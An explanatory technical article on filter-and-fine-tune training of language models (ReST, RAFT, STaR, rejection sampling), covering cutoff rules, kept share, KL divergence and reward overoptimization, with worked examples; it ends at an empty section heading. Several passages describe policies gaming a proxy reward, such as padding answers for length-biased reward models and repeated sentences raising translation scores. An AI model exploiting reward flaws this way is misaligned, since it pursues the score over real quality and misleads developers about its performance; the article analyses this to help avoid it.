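# Reward cutoffs in filter-and-fine-tune training and how raising them causes overoptimization

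## How filter-and-fine-tune training works

Filter-and-fine-tune training improves a language model using its own answers. A developer samples many answers from the model, scores them, discards the ones that score too low, and trains the model further on the rest. The developer can then repeat the cycle with the improved model. ReST, RAFT, STaR and expert iteration all work this way. Laboratories often call the procedure rejection sampling, after a statistical technique that draws samples from a simple distribution and rejects some of them to imitate a more complicated one.

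The cutoff (called the threshold in many papers) is the score an answer must exceed to be kept for fine-tuning. Raising it leaves fewer answers, with a higher average score. Whether those answers are also better depends on how well the score tracks quality, and no score tracks it perfectly.

### One round, step by step

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt $x$, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$. Answers sampled for the same prompt usually differ, and filtering depends on that variety. In *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert recommends sampling 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, because selection is noisy with too few.

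Next comes scoring. People cannot read millions of answers, so developers train a reward model to predict what people would prefer. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns to reproduce those choices. The standard assumption is that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

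$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. A lead of two points therefore predicts an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Only differences matter in this formula. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a cutoff of 3 means nothing until one knows which reward model produced the scores.

The developer then fine-tunes the policy on the answers that pass the cutoff, using the ordinary language-model training objective of making each token in those answers more probable. Fine-tuning doesn't use the discarded answers, which become less likely only because probabilities must sum to one.

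Most of the vocabulary for these steps comes from *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023). A Grow step samples and scores a new batch of answers. An Improve step filters that batch at one cutoff and fine-tunes the model on what remains. A round is one Grow step and the Improve steps that use its batch. The kept share, $q$, is the fraction of answers that pass the cutoff. The cutoff schedule is the planned sequence of cutoffs over a run, including the points at which a new batch is sampled.

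A developer can also use the scores without fine-tuning the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers each time it receives a prompt, and the developer returns the one with the highest score. Researchers often use this method as a baseline for methods that change the policy.

### Why the score is only a proxy

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. The gold reward is the measure treated as true quality, either human judgement or, in many experiments, a larger reward model used in its place. The two differ wherever the proxy reward model has learned a pattern that correlates with quality in its training data but doesn't itself make a response good.

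Annotators may prefer longer answers because they cover more, and a reward model can learn from this to score answers higher simply for being longer. DeepSeek-AI (2025) guarded against this in *DeepSeek-R1* by keeping the preferred and rejected answers in its reward-model data comparable in length.

Suppose a reward model lacks that correction, and its proxy reward equals true quality plus one point per 100 words. The policy writes four answers to a prompt. Two have 100 words each, with true qualities of 3 and 5. The third has 200 words and a true quality of 7. The fourth has 600 words, mostly padding, and a true quality of 4. Their proxy rewards are 4, 6, 9 and 10.

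| Cutoff | Kept share | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 7.25 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 8.33 | 5.33 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 9.50 | 5.50 |
| 9.5 | 1/4 | 10.00 | 4.00 |

Filtering with a cutoff of up to 8 raises both proxy reward and gold reward. A cutoff of 9.5 removes the best answer and keeps the padded one, so the mean gold reward drops below that of the unfiltered batch. This is overoptimization, in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. Fine-tuning on the padded answer also makes long answers more common in the next batch, so the next round has more padded answers to select from.

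Real reward models can have stranger flaws. Gulcehre's team scored translations with the most robust reward model they could find that doesn't need a reference translation. In hand-made tests, repeating a sentence occasionally raised its score, whether the translation was good or bad. Scores also varied widely among translations that human raters had marked low. The researchers suspect that the reward model was trained on mostly good translations and too few bad ones to score them reliably.

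If that is right, a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, and selection moves the policy towards exactly such answers. The usual measure of how far the policy has moved is the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy is zero when both give every answer the same probability. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of one nat means that the trained policy's answers are, in geometric mean, about 2.7 times as probable under that policy as under the starting one. The share of answers kept, the KL divergence and the gain in proxy reward together describe the selection pressure, which is how strongly filtering favours a high proxy reward.

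### ReST's two loops

ReST is the clearest published case of a cutoff schedule built into an algorithm. Its designers, at Google DeepMind, applied it to machine translation. The procedure begins with a policy trained on a dataset $D$ of source sentences and human translations, and then runs one loop inside another:

1. Grow: sample several answers per input from the current policy (100 per sentence in the German–English experiments), add them to $D$, and score everything with the reward model $R$. The result is the batch $D_g$.
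2. Improve: choose a cutoff $\tau_1$ above the batch's average reward and fine-tune on the examples that pass, for as long as reward on a held-out set keeps rising.
3. Raise the cutoff to $\tau_2 > \tau_1$, filter the same batch again, and continue fine-tuning from the policy that the last Improve step produced. Repeat for the planned number of Improve steps.
4. Return to the Grow step with the final policy.

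The filter function is an indicator:

$$F(x,y;\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(x,y) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each Improve step minimizes the filtered loss

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\left[F(x,y;\tau)\,\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $y_t$ for the answer's $t$-th token. (ReST also accepts other losses in place of $\mathcal{L}$.)

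Because $F$ is all or nothing, an answer that barely clears the cutoff counts as much as the best one in the batch. Gulcehre and colleagues also work out what an Improve step aims at when data are unlimited. If model samples make up a share $\lambda$ of the batch, and $p$ is the distribution of the human data, the target is

$$\pi^{\tau} \propto \left[(1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{old}}\right]\cdot \mathbf{1}[R > \tau].$$

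The target is the old mixture with every example at or below the cutoff removed. The remaining examples keep the same relative probabilities.

The mixture includes human translations to keep the policy from drifting too far. But they also have to pass the filter, so a high enough cutoff removes them along with the weak samples.

Reusing a batch saves money because sampling from a large model is expensive. But each time the cutoff rises, the training set shrinks, and language models quickly overfit small datasets. ReST therefore lowers the learning rate at each Improve step.

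When judging a run, it matters most that the same reward model filters the answers, decides when an Improve step ends and picks which checkpoint to keep. Nothing in either loop measures gold reward. Human raters scored the answers only afterwards, and their ratings put the ReST variants in a different order from the reward model's scores.

### The relatives of ReST

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) keeps a fixed share of answers, $1/K$. The policy samples $K$ answers to each prompt in a batch, the reward model ranks them, and the policy is fine-tuned on only the top one. The updated policy then samples again, so each round trains it to imitate its own best-of-n answers. An optional penalty subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ from each score before the ranking, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. This lowers the scores of answers that the starting model would almost never have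 produced.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed expert iteration for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A slow tree search (the expert) finds strong moves, a neural network (the apprentice) learns to predict them, and the improved network then guides the next search. For language models, repeated sampling can replace the search. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) sampled 96 solutions to each maths question and removed wrong and duplicate ones before fine-tuning.

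In STaR, the model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the reasoning enters the training set only if it ends in the known correct answer. Questions the model always fails therefore contribute nothing, so Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the model the correct answer to those questions as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) presents ReST-EM, a simplified version of ReST for maths and coding problems. It replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or rule that marks each answer correct (1) or incorrect (0). Any cutoff from 0 up to, but not including, 1 keeps only the correct answers. Raising the cutoff within a batch would therefore change nothing, so ReST-EM omits that step.

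| Method | What scores the answers | Improve steps per batch | Where fine-tuning starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReST | reward model | several, at rising cutoffs | previous policy |
| RAFT | reward model | one | current policy |
| Expert iteration (language version) | mainly a verifier | one | pretrained base model |
| STaR | match with the known answer | one | original model |
| ReST-EM | verifier | one | base model |

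The last column of the table shows whether each round of fine-tuning continues from the last policy or restarts from the original model. Continuing adds each round's changes to the earlier ones. A method that restarts uses the latest policy only to generate training data, then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on that data. Zelikman and colleagues restart to avoid overfitting, and Havrilla and colleagues found restarting crucial for the best performance. Singh and colleagues compared both approaches and found similar results on the target task, but much better transfer to other tasks with restarting.

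Earlier selection still affects training after a restart, because the fresh copy learns from answers written by a policy that was itself trained on selected answers. If the first round favoured padding, the second round's data will contain more of it.

### Filtering in current training pipelines

OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat were early examples of rejection sampling, and both used reward models as the filter. The pipelines that labs have described since 2025 more often use filtering alongside policy-gradient reinforcement learning (RL), which raises or lowers each sampled answer's probability in proportion to its relative reward. PPO and GRPO are the common algorithms of this type.

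DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented example. After a first stage of GRPO, the developers sampled several answers per prompt from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones, which gave them about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added roughly 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, then fine-tuned on the combined set for two epochs. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model, reports that this fine-tuning started again from the base model. The developers then ran a second stage of RL. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B among those that followed the recipe.

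Most of R1's filter used simple rules to check whether answers were correct. DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, large-scale reinforcement learning exploits their flaws, which many papers call reward hacking. But the filtering stage also included questions that simple rules couldn't mark. For these, it used a learned judge, DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model from the same laboratory, to compare the answer with the reference solution.

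*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a more recent case that combines several filters. It covers a vision-language model for robots and other physical tasks, whose developers put rejection sampling between two stages of GRPO. They sampled four answers per query and discarded any whose reward fell below a cutoff, which they set separately for each type of task. For many tasks the reward gives partial credit, for instance for pointing close to the right spot. They also used a language model to reject answers with incoherent or repetitive reasoning, and they favoured queries on which the surviving answers agreed. About a million examples remained.

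The developers then trained a fresh model from the pretraining checkpoint because they thought the RL-trained model's distribution of answers was too narrow. They needed only one pass, and DeepSeek also built its dataset in a single filtering stage, so neither team had to plan a rising cutoff.

Developers of software agents filter in much the same way. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls rejection-sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training agents. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, this means keeping only the runs whose final patch passes the tests. The JetBrains researchers object that this wastes a lot of data, since a large portion of attempts at hard tasks fail and the failed runs may be partly correct. They instead keep failed runs in the training data but exclude from the loss the steps that a second model judges wrong.

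At least one laboratory has also replaced a filtering step with another method. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training expert models for separate domains and using rejection sampling on their answers to build the final model's fine-tuning data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the experts but combines them by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the experts assign to them.

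## Choosing what kind of cutoff to use

ReST applies the same cutoff score to every prompt's answers. RAFT keeps the best of $K$ answers to each prompt, so its cutoff is in effect the second-best answer's score, which varies by prompt. The choice affects which prompts reach the training set, as well as how good the kept answers are.

Developers have five main options:

1. An absolute cutoff applies one score to all prompts.
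2. A batch share ranks all the answers in a batch together and keeps the top fraction.
3. A per-prompt percentile keeps the top fraction of the answers to each prompt.
4. Top-of-$K$ selection keeps only the best answer to each prompt.
5. Interpolation places each prompt's cutoff part of the way between its mean score and its highest score.

Gulcehre and colleagues tested interpolation as a variant of ReST. The cutoff for prompt $x$ is

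$$\tau_\gamma(x) = \gamma\,V_{\max}(x) + (1-\gamma)\,V_{\text{mean}}(x),$$

where $V_{\max}(x)$ and $V_{\text{mean}}(x)$ are the highest and mean scores among the sampled answers to $x$. With $\gamma = 0$, every answer that beats its prompt's average survives. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, only the best answer does. (At exactly 1 nothing survives, because no answer can exceed the maximum.)

### An easy prompt and a hard one

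Suppose a policy writes five answers to an easy prompt and five to a hard one. The easy prompt's answers score 9.0, 8.8, 8.6, 8.4 and 5.2, with a mean of 8. The hard prompt's answers score 4.0, 2.0, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.0, with a mean of 2.

| Rule | Kept, easy prompt | Kept, hard prompt | Mean score of kept answers | Mean gain over the prompt's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cutoff of 6 | 9.0, 8.8, 8.6, 8.4 | none | 8.70 | 0.70 |
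| Top 40% of the batch | 9.0, 8.8, 8.6, 8.4 | none | 8.70 | 0.70 |
| Top 40% for each prompt | 9.0, 8.8 | 4.0, 2.0 | 5.95 | 0.95 |
| Best of 5 for each prompt | 9.0 | 4.0 | 6.50 | 1.50 |
| Interpolation, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 9.0, 8.8, 8.6 | 4.0 | 7.60 | 1.10 |

All of these rules except best-of-5 keep four answers out of ten, but they produce quite different training sets. The absolute cutoff drops the hard prompt entirely. The per-prompt percentile keeps a hard-prompt answer that scored 2.0 and drops an easy-prompt answer that scored 8.6. The hard prompt's best answer scored lower than the easy prompt's worst. If the scores are right, every per-prompt rule in the table trains the policy on at least one poor answer.

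That isn't necessarily a mistake. An answer scoring 4.0 is poor, but it scores twice as high as what this policy usually writes for that prompt. The last column of the table compares the kept answers with the policy's usual ones, and the absolute cutoff does worst on this measure. Its kept answers have a high mean score mostly because they all belong to the easy prompt. Users will ask hard questions whatever the training set contains, so the mean score of the kept answers is a poor guide to how much the policy stands to improve.

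### Cutoffs that all prompts share

An absolute cutoff keeps every answer that scores above it, which may be all the answers to a prompt or none. In ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues used cutoffs between 0.7 and 0.99 on rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They note that a single cutoff may leave harder source sentences with no training data, but an absolute cutoff never requires keeping a bad answer to fill a quota.

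The share of answers a cutoff keeps is also hard to predict. In *Poolwise*, a study of reward models as data filters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) chose cutoffs that kept 30% of the answers to half of a set of prompts. The same cutoffs kept 26% to 35% of the answers to the other half, and 46% to 60% on a different dataset for five of the six reward models. A cutoff copied from someone else's run can therefore keep a much larger or smaller share than it did there.

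An absolute cutoff makes most sense when the score has a fixed meaning, such as the fraction of tests a program passes. It also suits cases where training on a bad answer would do more harm than skipping a prompt. A compromise is to set a separate cutoff for each type of task, as Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 does.

A batch share fixes the size of the training set in advance, but the quality of the answers can vary. It matched the absolute cutoff in the example only because a cutoff of 6 happened to pass 40% of the answers. If every score in the next batch rose by one point, the absolute cutoff would also admit the easy prompt's fifth answer, now at 6.2, while the top 40% would still be the same four answers. In a bad batch, the top 40% may include many bad answers.

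A batch share, like an absolute cutoff, applies one cutoff to the answers from all prompts, so some prompts can have more answers kept than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with five prompts and four answers each, where keeping the top five answers overall takes two from one prompt and none from another. A batch share is a reasonable choice for a developer with a fixed training budget and scores that can be compared across prompts. If the policy writes only one answer per prompt, answers can't be ranked within a prompt, so a shared cutoff is the only option.

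### Whether scores can be compared across prompts

Dong and colleagues considered a version of RAFT that samples one answer per prompt and keeps the top $1/K$ of the batch. They call this global ranking, and they call ranking answers to the same prompt local ranking. They thought global ranking was more sample-efficient but mainly used local ranking, because their reward model had learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. They argue that the prompt strongly affects the score, so comparing scores across prompts is "meaningless".

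The argument rests on the training objective, in which only score differences count. Take any reward model $r$ and add an amount that depends on the prompt alone:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x).$$

For two answers to the same prompt, $f(x)$ cancels, so $r'$ and $r$ predict the same human choices, and comparing such answers cannot show which reward function is right. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, treats such reward functions as equivalent. They also lead to the same optimal policy in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so $f(x)$ is harmless there.

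Adding a constant to every score for one prompt can change which answers a shared cutoff keeps. Adding 5 to the hard prompt's scores in the example gives 9.0, 7.0, 6.8, 6.2 and 6.0. This doesn't change the reward model's predictions about human preferences, but an absolute cutoff of 6 now keeps four of the prompt's answers instead of none, and the top 40% of the batch now includes one of the prompt's answers. All three per-prompt rules keep the same answers as before. This includes interpolation, because the prompt's mean and maximum both rise by 5.

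Real reward models do have large offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a collection of answers with human ratings, the share was 34% to 64% for six open reward models of seven to eight billion parameters, but about zero for the human ratings. The models also tended to score answers lower when the prompt was longer, while the human ratings didn't clearly show this pattern.

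Some offsets are plainly undesirable. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) held answers fixed and changed only a demographic attribute in the prompt. The reward model it tested systematically scored the same answers higher when the prompt was the white or male version. A shared cutoff would tend to keep more answers to those prompts, even if the answers were identical.

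Still, differences in reward between prompts carry some information about answer quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used the six reward models to pick the top 30% of answers from the original HelpSteer, which has 378 suitable prompts with four answers each. People had rated the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The selected answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then estimated each prompt's average reward from a separate set of answers and subtracted it from the scores, which removes the prompt's offset without changing any ranking within a prompt. When they selected answers by the adjusted scores, the mean helpfulness rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. On a test of instruction following, the share of selected answers that followed the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points.

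So the offsets in these models contain useful information about which prompts received good answers, but also a lot of noise. It is unclear whether a developer should use that information, because a training set can earn higher ratings just by containing easier prompts, as the worked example shows. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one small model on preference data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by adjusted scores. The two datasets overlapped by only 30%, yet the judges preferred neither model. The test was weak, since neither model clearly beat the model it started from and the judges often changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed.

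A developer who wants a shared cutoff can train the reward model on each prompt's average human rating as well as the differences between answers. The same study compared a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained this way with a version that learned only the differences. The top 30% of answers to new prompts had a mean rating 0.118 points higher with the first version. The second was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), so a benchmark that tests only same-prompt ranking would give a higher score to the version that is worse for a shared cutoff.

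Annotators could also compare answers to different prompts, which would give the reward model evidence about the offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows such comparisons and shows that, under plausible assumptions, they improve annotation quality because the answers tend to differ more in quality.

A reward model can also be trained without comparisons. *WildReward* (2026) describes one that learns from users' reactions to single answers, with the reactions sorted into four ordered levels. But this doesn't guarantee better selection. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included this model in their HelpSteer test, its top 30% of answers had a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six models.

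### Cutoffs set prompt by prompt

A per-prompt percentile cutoff keeps the same number of answers for every prompt if each prompt starts with the same number. It discards some good answers to easy prompts and keeps some weak answers to hard ones. It suits cases where scores aren't comparable across prompts and the developer wants several different answers to each prompt, so that the policy doesn't learn a single phrasing.

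Gulcehre and colleagues tried percentile cutoffs on German–English translation. The policy's reward rose as they raised the percentile, but the gains shrank after the 90th, which keeps about ten of the 100 translations sampled per sentence. Absolute cutoffs gave generally similar results. Sentences in one translation dataset probably vary less in difficulty than the questions people ask a chatbot, so the choice of cutoff may matter more for other tasks. The smaller gains after the 90th percentile show only that stricter cutoffs added little proxy reward, and gold reward could have peaked earlier.

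Interpolation lets the number of kept answers vary with the scores. In the example, it keeps three answers to the easy prompt because their scores are nearly tied, and one to the hard prompt because that answer scores well above the others. This suits prompts that differ in how many good answers they get. On the German–English data, interpolation gave results similar to percentiles. Raising $\gamma$ helped substantially in runs with one Improve step, and in runs with several steps, how it was raised made a large difference to the result.

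If the reward model badly overrates one answer, the formula raises the cutoff for all the others, because it depends on the maximum score. Suppose the easy prompt's best answer is padding that the reward model scores at 15 instead of 9. The prompt's mean becomes 9.2 and its cutoff, with $\gamma = 0.5$, becomes 12.1, so only the padded answer passes. Top-of-$K$ selection with a top 40% cutoff would also keep the padded answer, but it would keep the sound answer at 8.8 too.

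Meta's developers also used top-$K$ selection, RAFT's rule, for *Llama 2* (2023). They sampled answers only from their largest chat model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on those answers. The rule only requires the reward model to pick the best answer to a given prompt. Reward models usually learn something close to this from same-prompt comparisons, so the rule is a sensible default for them.

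Dong and colleagues tested how errors in the offset affect RAFT. In one run they picked about a fifth of the prompts at random, shifted all the scores for each by an amount between −0.75 and 1, and added further random noise to every answer's score. RAFT still performed well, whereas similar noise slowed PPO and lowered the true reward it reached. The test supports local ranking, but they didn't run the global version of RAFT under the same noise for comparison.

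Keeping only the best of $K$ answers requires a lot of sampling. SWIFT's *Reinforced Fine-Tuning*, the documentation of an open training toolkit, warns that sampling usually takes much longer than training, and at $K = 32$ the developer throws away 31 of every 32 answers. If all $K$ answers are bad, the best of them still enters the training set. A low absolute floor, applied after the ranking, can remove the worst of these examples.

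### Setting K and the sampling temperature

With top-of-$K$ selection, raising $K$ has the same effect as raising the cutoff. The temperature, which controls how varied the policy's samples are, also matters. A higher temperature makes the policy pick unlikely words more often. Dong and colleagues varied both $K$ and temperature while training LLaMA-7B, an early Meta language model, on conversations meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. Before RAFT, the model's mean reward on test prompts was 0.772.

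| K | Temperature | Mean reward of the best of K before RAFT | Final reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.198 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.180 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.143 |
| 16 | 0.85 | not given | 2.251 |
| 32 | 0.85 | not given | 2.329 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 3.43 | 2.294 |

At a temperature of 0.85, raising $K$ from 8 to 16 and then to 32 lifted the final reward from 2.180 to 2.251 and 2.329. Each doubling added about 0.07 to 0.08 points, which is small compared with the 1.4 points gained by RAFT with $K = 8$. In runs at a temperature of 1.0, quadrupling $K$ from 8 to 32 increased training time only from 5 hours to about 7, partly because the larger $K$ needed fewer rounds.

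These are proxy rewards again, but a human evaluation gives some evidence about gold reward. Judges compared the $K = 32$ and $K = 8$ models on 100 prompts and preferred the $K = 32$ model on 40 and the $K = 8$ model on 24, with 36 ties. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that $K = 32$ was already too much selection in this setting.

Temperature had a smaller effect on the final reward but a large effect on what the filter selected. The best of eight answers from the starting model had a mean reward of 3.41 at temperature 0.7 and 2.48 at 1.0. An absolute cutoff of 3 would be below this mean at 0.7 and above it at 1.0. Changing the temperature during a run therefore changes the selection, even if the cutoff stays the same.

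The policy trained at a temperature of 1.0 wrote the most diverse answers. Dong and colleagues suspected that higher temperatures helped it generalize, since the policy trained at 0.7 did much worse on test prompts than on training prompts. A larger $K$ can make up for the lower scores at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 1.0, sampling 32 answers brought the starting best-of-$K$ reward back to 3.43, and the final reward of 2.294 was higher than in any $K = 8$ run. They advise using the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensibly, which a developer can judge by reading the filtered answers, and then raising $K$.

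With an absolute cutoff, the developer has to set the temperature and the cutoff together. Gulcehre and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 because this often produced a broad range of rewards. *B-STaR* (2024), a method that tunes self-training as it runs, tried many combinations of temperature and cutoff and found a temperature of 1.1 with a cutoff of −0.1 to be the stable one. On ReST's reward scale of 0 to 1, that cutoff would keep every sample.

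### Testing the choice on a small batch

A developer can compare cutoff rules before committing to a long run. One way, following Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, is to have people rate a sample of answers on an absolute scale, apply each rule to the sample, and compare the ratings of the answers each rule keeps. Counting the kept answers for each prompt also helps, because otherwise a rule can look good by keeping mostly answers to easy prompts.

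*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests training on randomly selected answers as a control. When the filter keeps the best answer to each prompt, the control keeps a random one instead. When the filter keeps the top answers overall, the control uses the same number drawn at random from the whole batch. If the filtered run doesn't beat the control, the reward model isn't adding anything useful on those prompts. With a filter that keeps the top answers overall, though, the two training sets also contain different mixes of prompts. A stricter control would randomly select as many answers to each prompt as the filter kept, so that any remaining difference comes from the answers themselves.

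## Measuring how strongly a cutoff selects

The share of answers that pass the cutoff can be compared across runs, unlike the cutoff itself, which depends on each reward model's scale. This share also determines how far filtering moves the distribution of answers and, if scores follow a normal distribution, how much filtering raises the average score. The formulas below assume unlimited samples and fine-tuning that reproduces the filtered distribution exactly.

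### From kept share to KL divergence

Take a single prompt, and suppose that the starting policy's answers pass the cutoff with probability $q$. Filtering removes every answer that fails. The passing answers had a total probability of $q$, and their probabilities must now add up to one, so each becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before:

$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y \mid x)/q & \text{if } R(x,y) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

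The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's answers. The ratio is the same for all of them, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log\frac{1}{q}.$$

Keeping half of the answers gives 0.69 nats, and each further halving adds 0.69. The formula doesn't depend on how much the scores differ.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for a procedure that samples until an answer reaches a threshold, which produces the same distribution as a filter. They also show that a filtered answer outscores a fresh one from the starting policy with probability $1 - q/2$, counting a tie as half a win. When $q$ is 10%, this probability is 95%, because the fresh answer fails the cutoff and loses 90% of the time, and has an even chance of winning otherwise.

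A cutoff shared by all prompts changes the mix of prompts as well as the selection of answers within each prompt, and $\log(1/q)$ for the whole batch combines both changes. In the earlier example with an easy prompt and a hard one, a cutoff of 6 kept four answers out of ten, which gives $\log(10/4)$, or 0.92 nats. All four belonged to the easy prompt, so dropping the hard prompt accounts for $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, and choosing four of the easy prompt's five answers accounts for only $\log(5/4)$, or 0.22 nats. To estimate how far the policy's answers will move, a developer should therefore compute the kept share separately for each prompt.

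A small divergence limits how much filtering can raise or lower gold reward. If gold reward has a fixed range, keeping half of the answers can move its mean by at most half of that range. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general limit, the range times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. When the KL divergence is above 2 nats, this limit exceeds the whole range and no longer constrains the change in the mean.

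Fine-tuning won't match the filtered distribution exactly. Stopping early leaves the policy short of it, and overfitting to a few examples can move the policy further away. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises the KL divergence without raising proxy or gold reward. So $\log(1/q)$ gives the KL divergence of the training target, and the developer still has to measure the trained policy's divergence.

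### The gain in proxy reward

To find the gain in proxy reward, one needs to know how the scores are distributed. The simplest assumption is a normal distribution. Rescale the scores $s$ so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, let $t$ be the cutoff on this scale, and let $\varphi$ be the normal density. The mean score of the kept answers is

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid s > t] = \frac{1}{q}\int_t^\infty s\,\varphi(s)\,ds = \frac{\varphi(t)}{q}.$$

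The integral is easy because $s\,\varphi(s)$ is the derivative of $-\varphi(s)$. Since the mean before filtering is 0, the result is also the gain from filtering.

| Kept share | Cutoff (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | Mean gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.61 | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 6.91 | 3.37 |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from keeping 10% of answers to keeping 1% requires ten times as many samples per kept answer and adds 2.30 nats, for a further gain of 0.91 standard deviations. Going from 1% to 0.1% requires another tenfold increase in samples and adds another 2.30 nats, but the further gain is only 0.70 standard deviations.

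This mathematics is much older than language models. Animal and plant breeders practise truncation selection, in which only the top share of a population reproduces, and they call $\varphi(t)/q$ the selection intensity. The cross-entropy method, an optimization algorithm from the 1990s, applies the same kind of selection repeatedly. It samples candidate solutions, keeps the top share, refits the sampling distribution to them and samples again. Filter-and-fine-tune training follows the same steps with a language model as the sampling distribution.

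### How best-of-n differs from a cutoff

Best-of-10 and a top-10% cutoff both use ten samples for each answer they keep, but they don't select equally hard. Let $u$ be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner of $n$ samples, the other $n-1$ must all score lower, so its density is $n\,u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over winners:

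$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for a winner. For large $n$ this is almost a full nat below $\log n$, the divergence of a cutoff with $q = 1/n$.

| Rule | Samples per kept answer | KL divergence (nats) | Mean gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
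| Top 1% | 100 | 4.61 | 2.67 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 |

Best-of-10 keeps one answer from every group of ten, even when none is in the policy's top 10%, which happens with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A cutoff at the top 10% would keep nothing from such a group, and would keep two or more answers from a group with that many in the top 10%.

A cutoff gains more reward than best-of-n for the same number of samples, but less for the same KL divergence. At a KL divergence of 1.40 nats, a cutoff keeps about 25% of answers and raises the mean reward by 1.28 standard deviations, while best-of-10 raises it by 1.54. Beirami's team reached the same conclusion by comparing win rates instead of mean rewards.

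Beirami and colleagues show that the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound from order statistics, the mathematics of the largest of several random draws. The derivation above assumes that no two samples tie. If a policy has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, best-of-100 almost always returns the better one. The true divergence is about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.62.

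The formula is nearly exact for long answers, which a policy almost never repeats word for word, but it overstates the divergence for questions such as "What is the capital of France?", even at an $n$ of about 20. A cutoff's $\log(1/q)$ does not overstate it, as long as $q$ is the true probability of passing. In the two-answer example, a cutoff between the two scores keeps half the samples, and $\log(1/q)$ correctly gives 0.69.

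### Gold reward in the normal model

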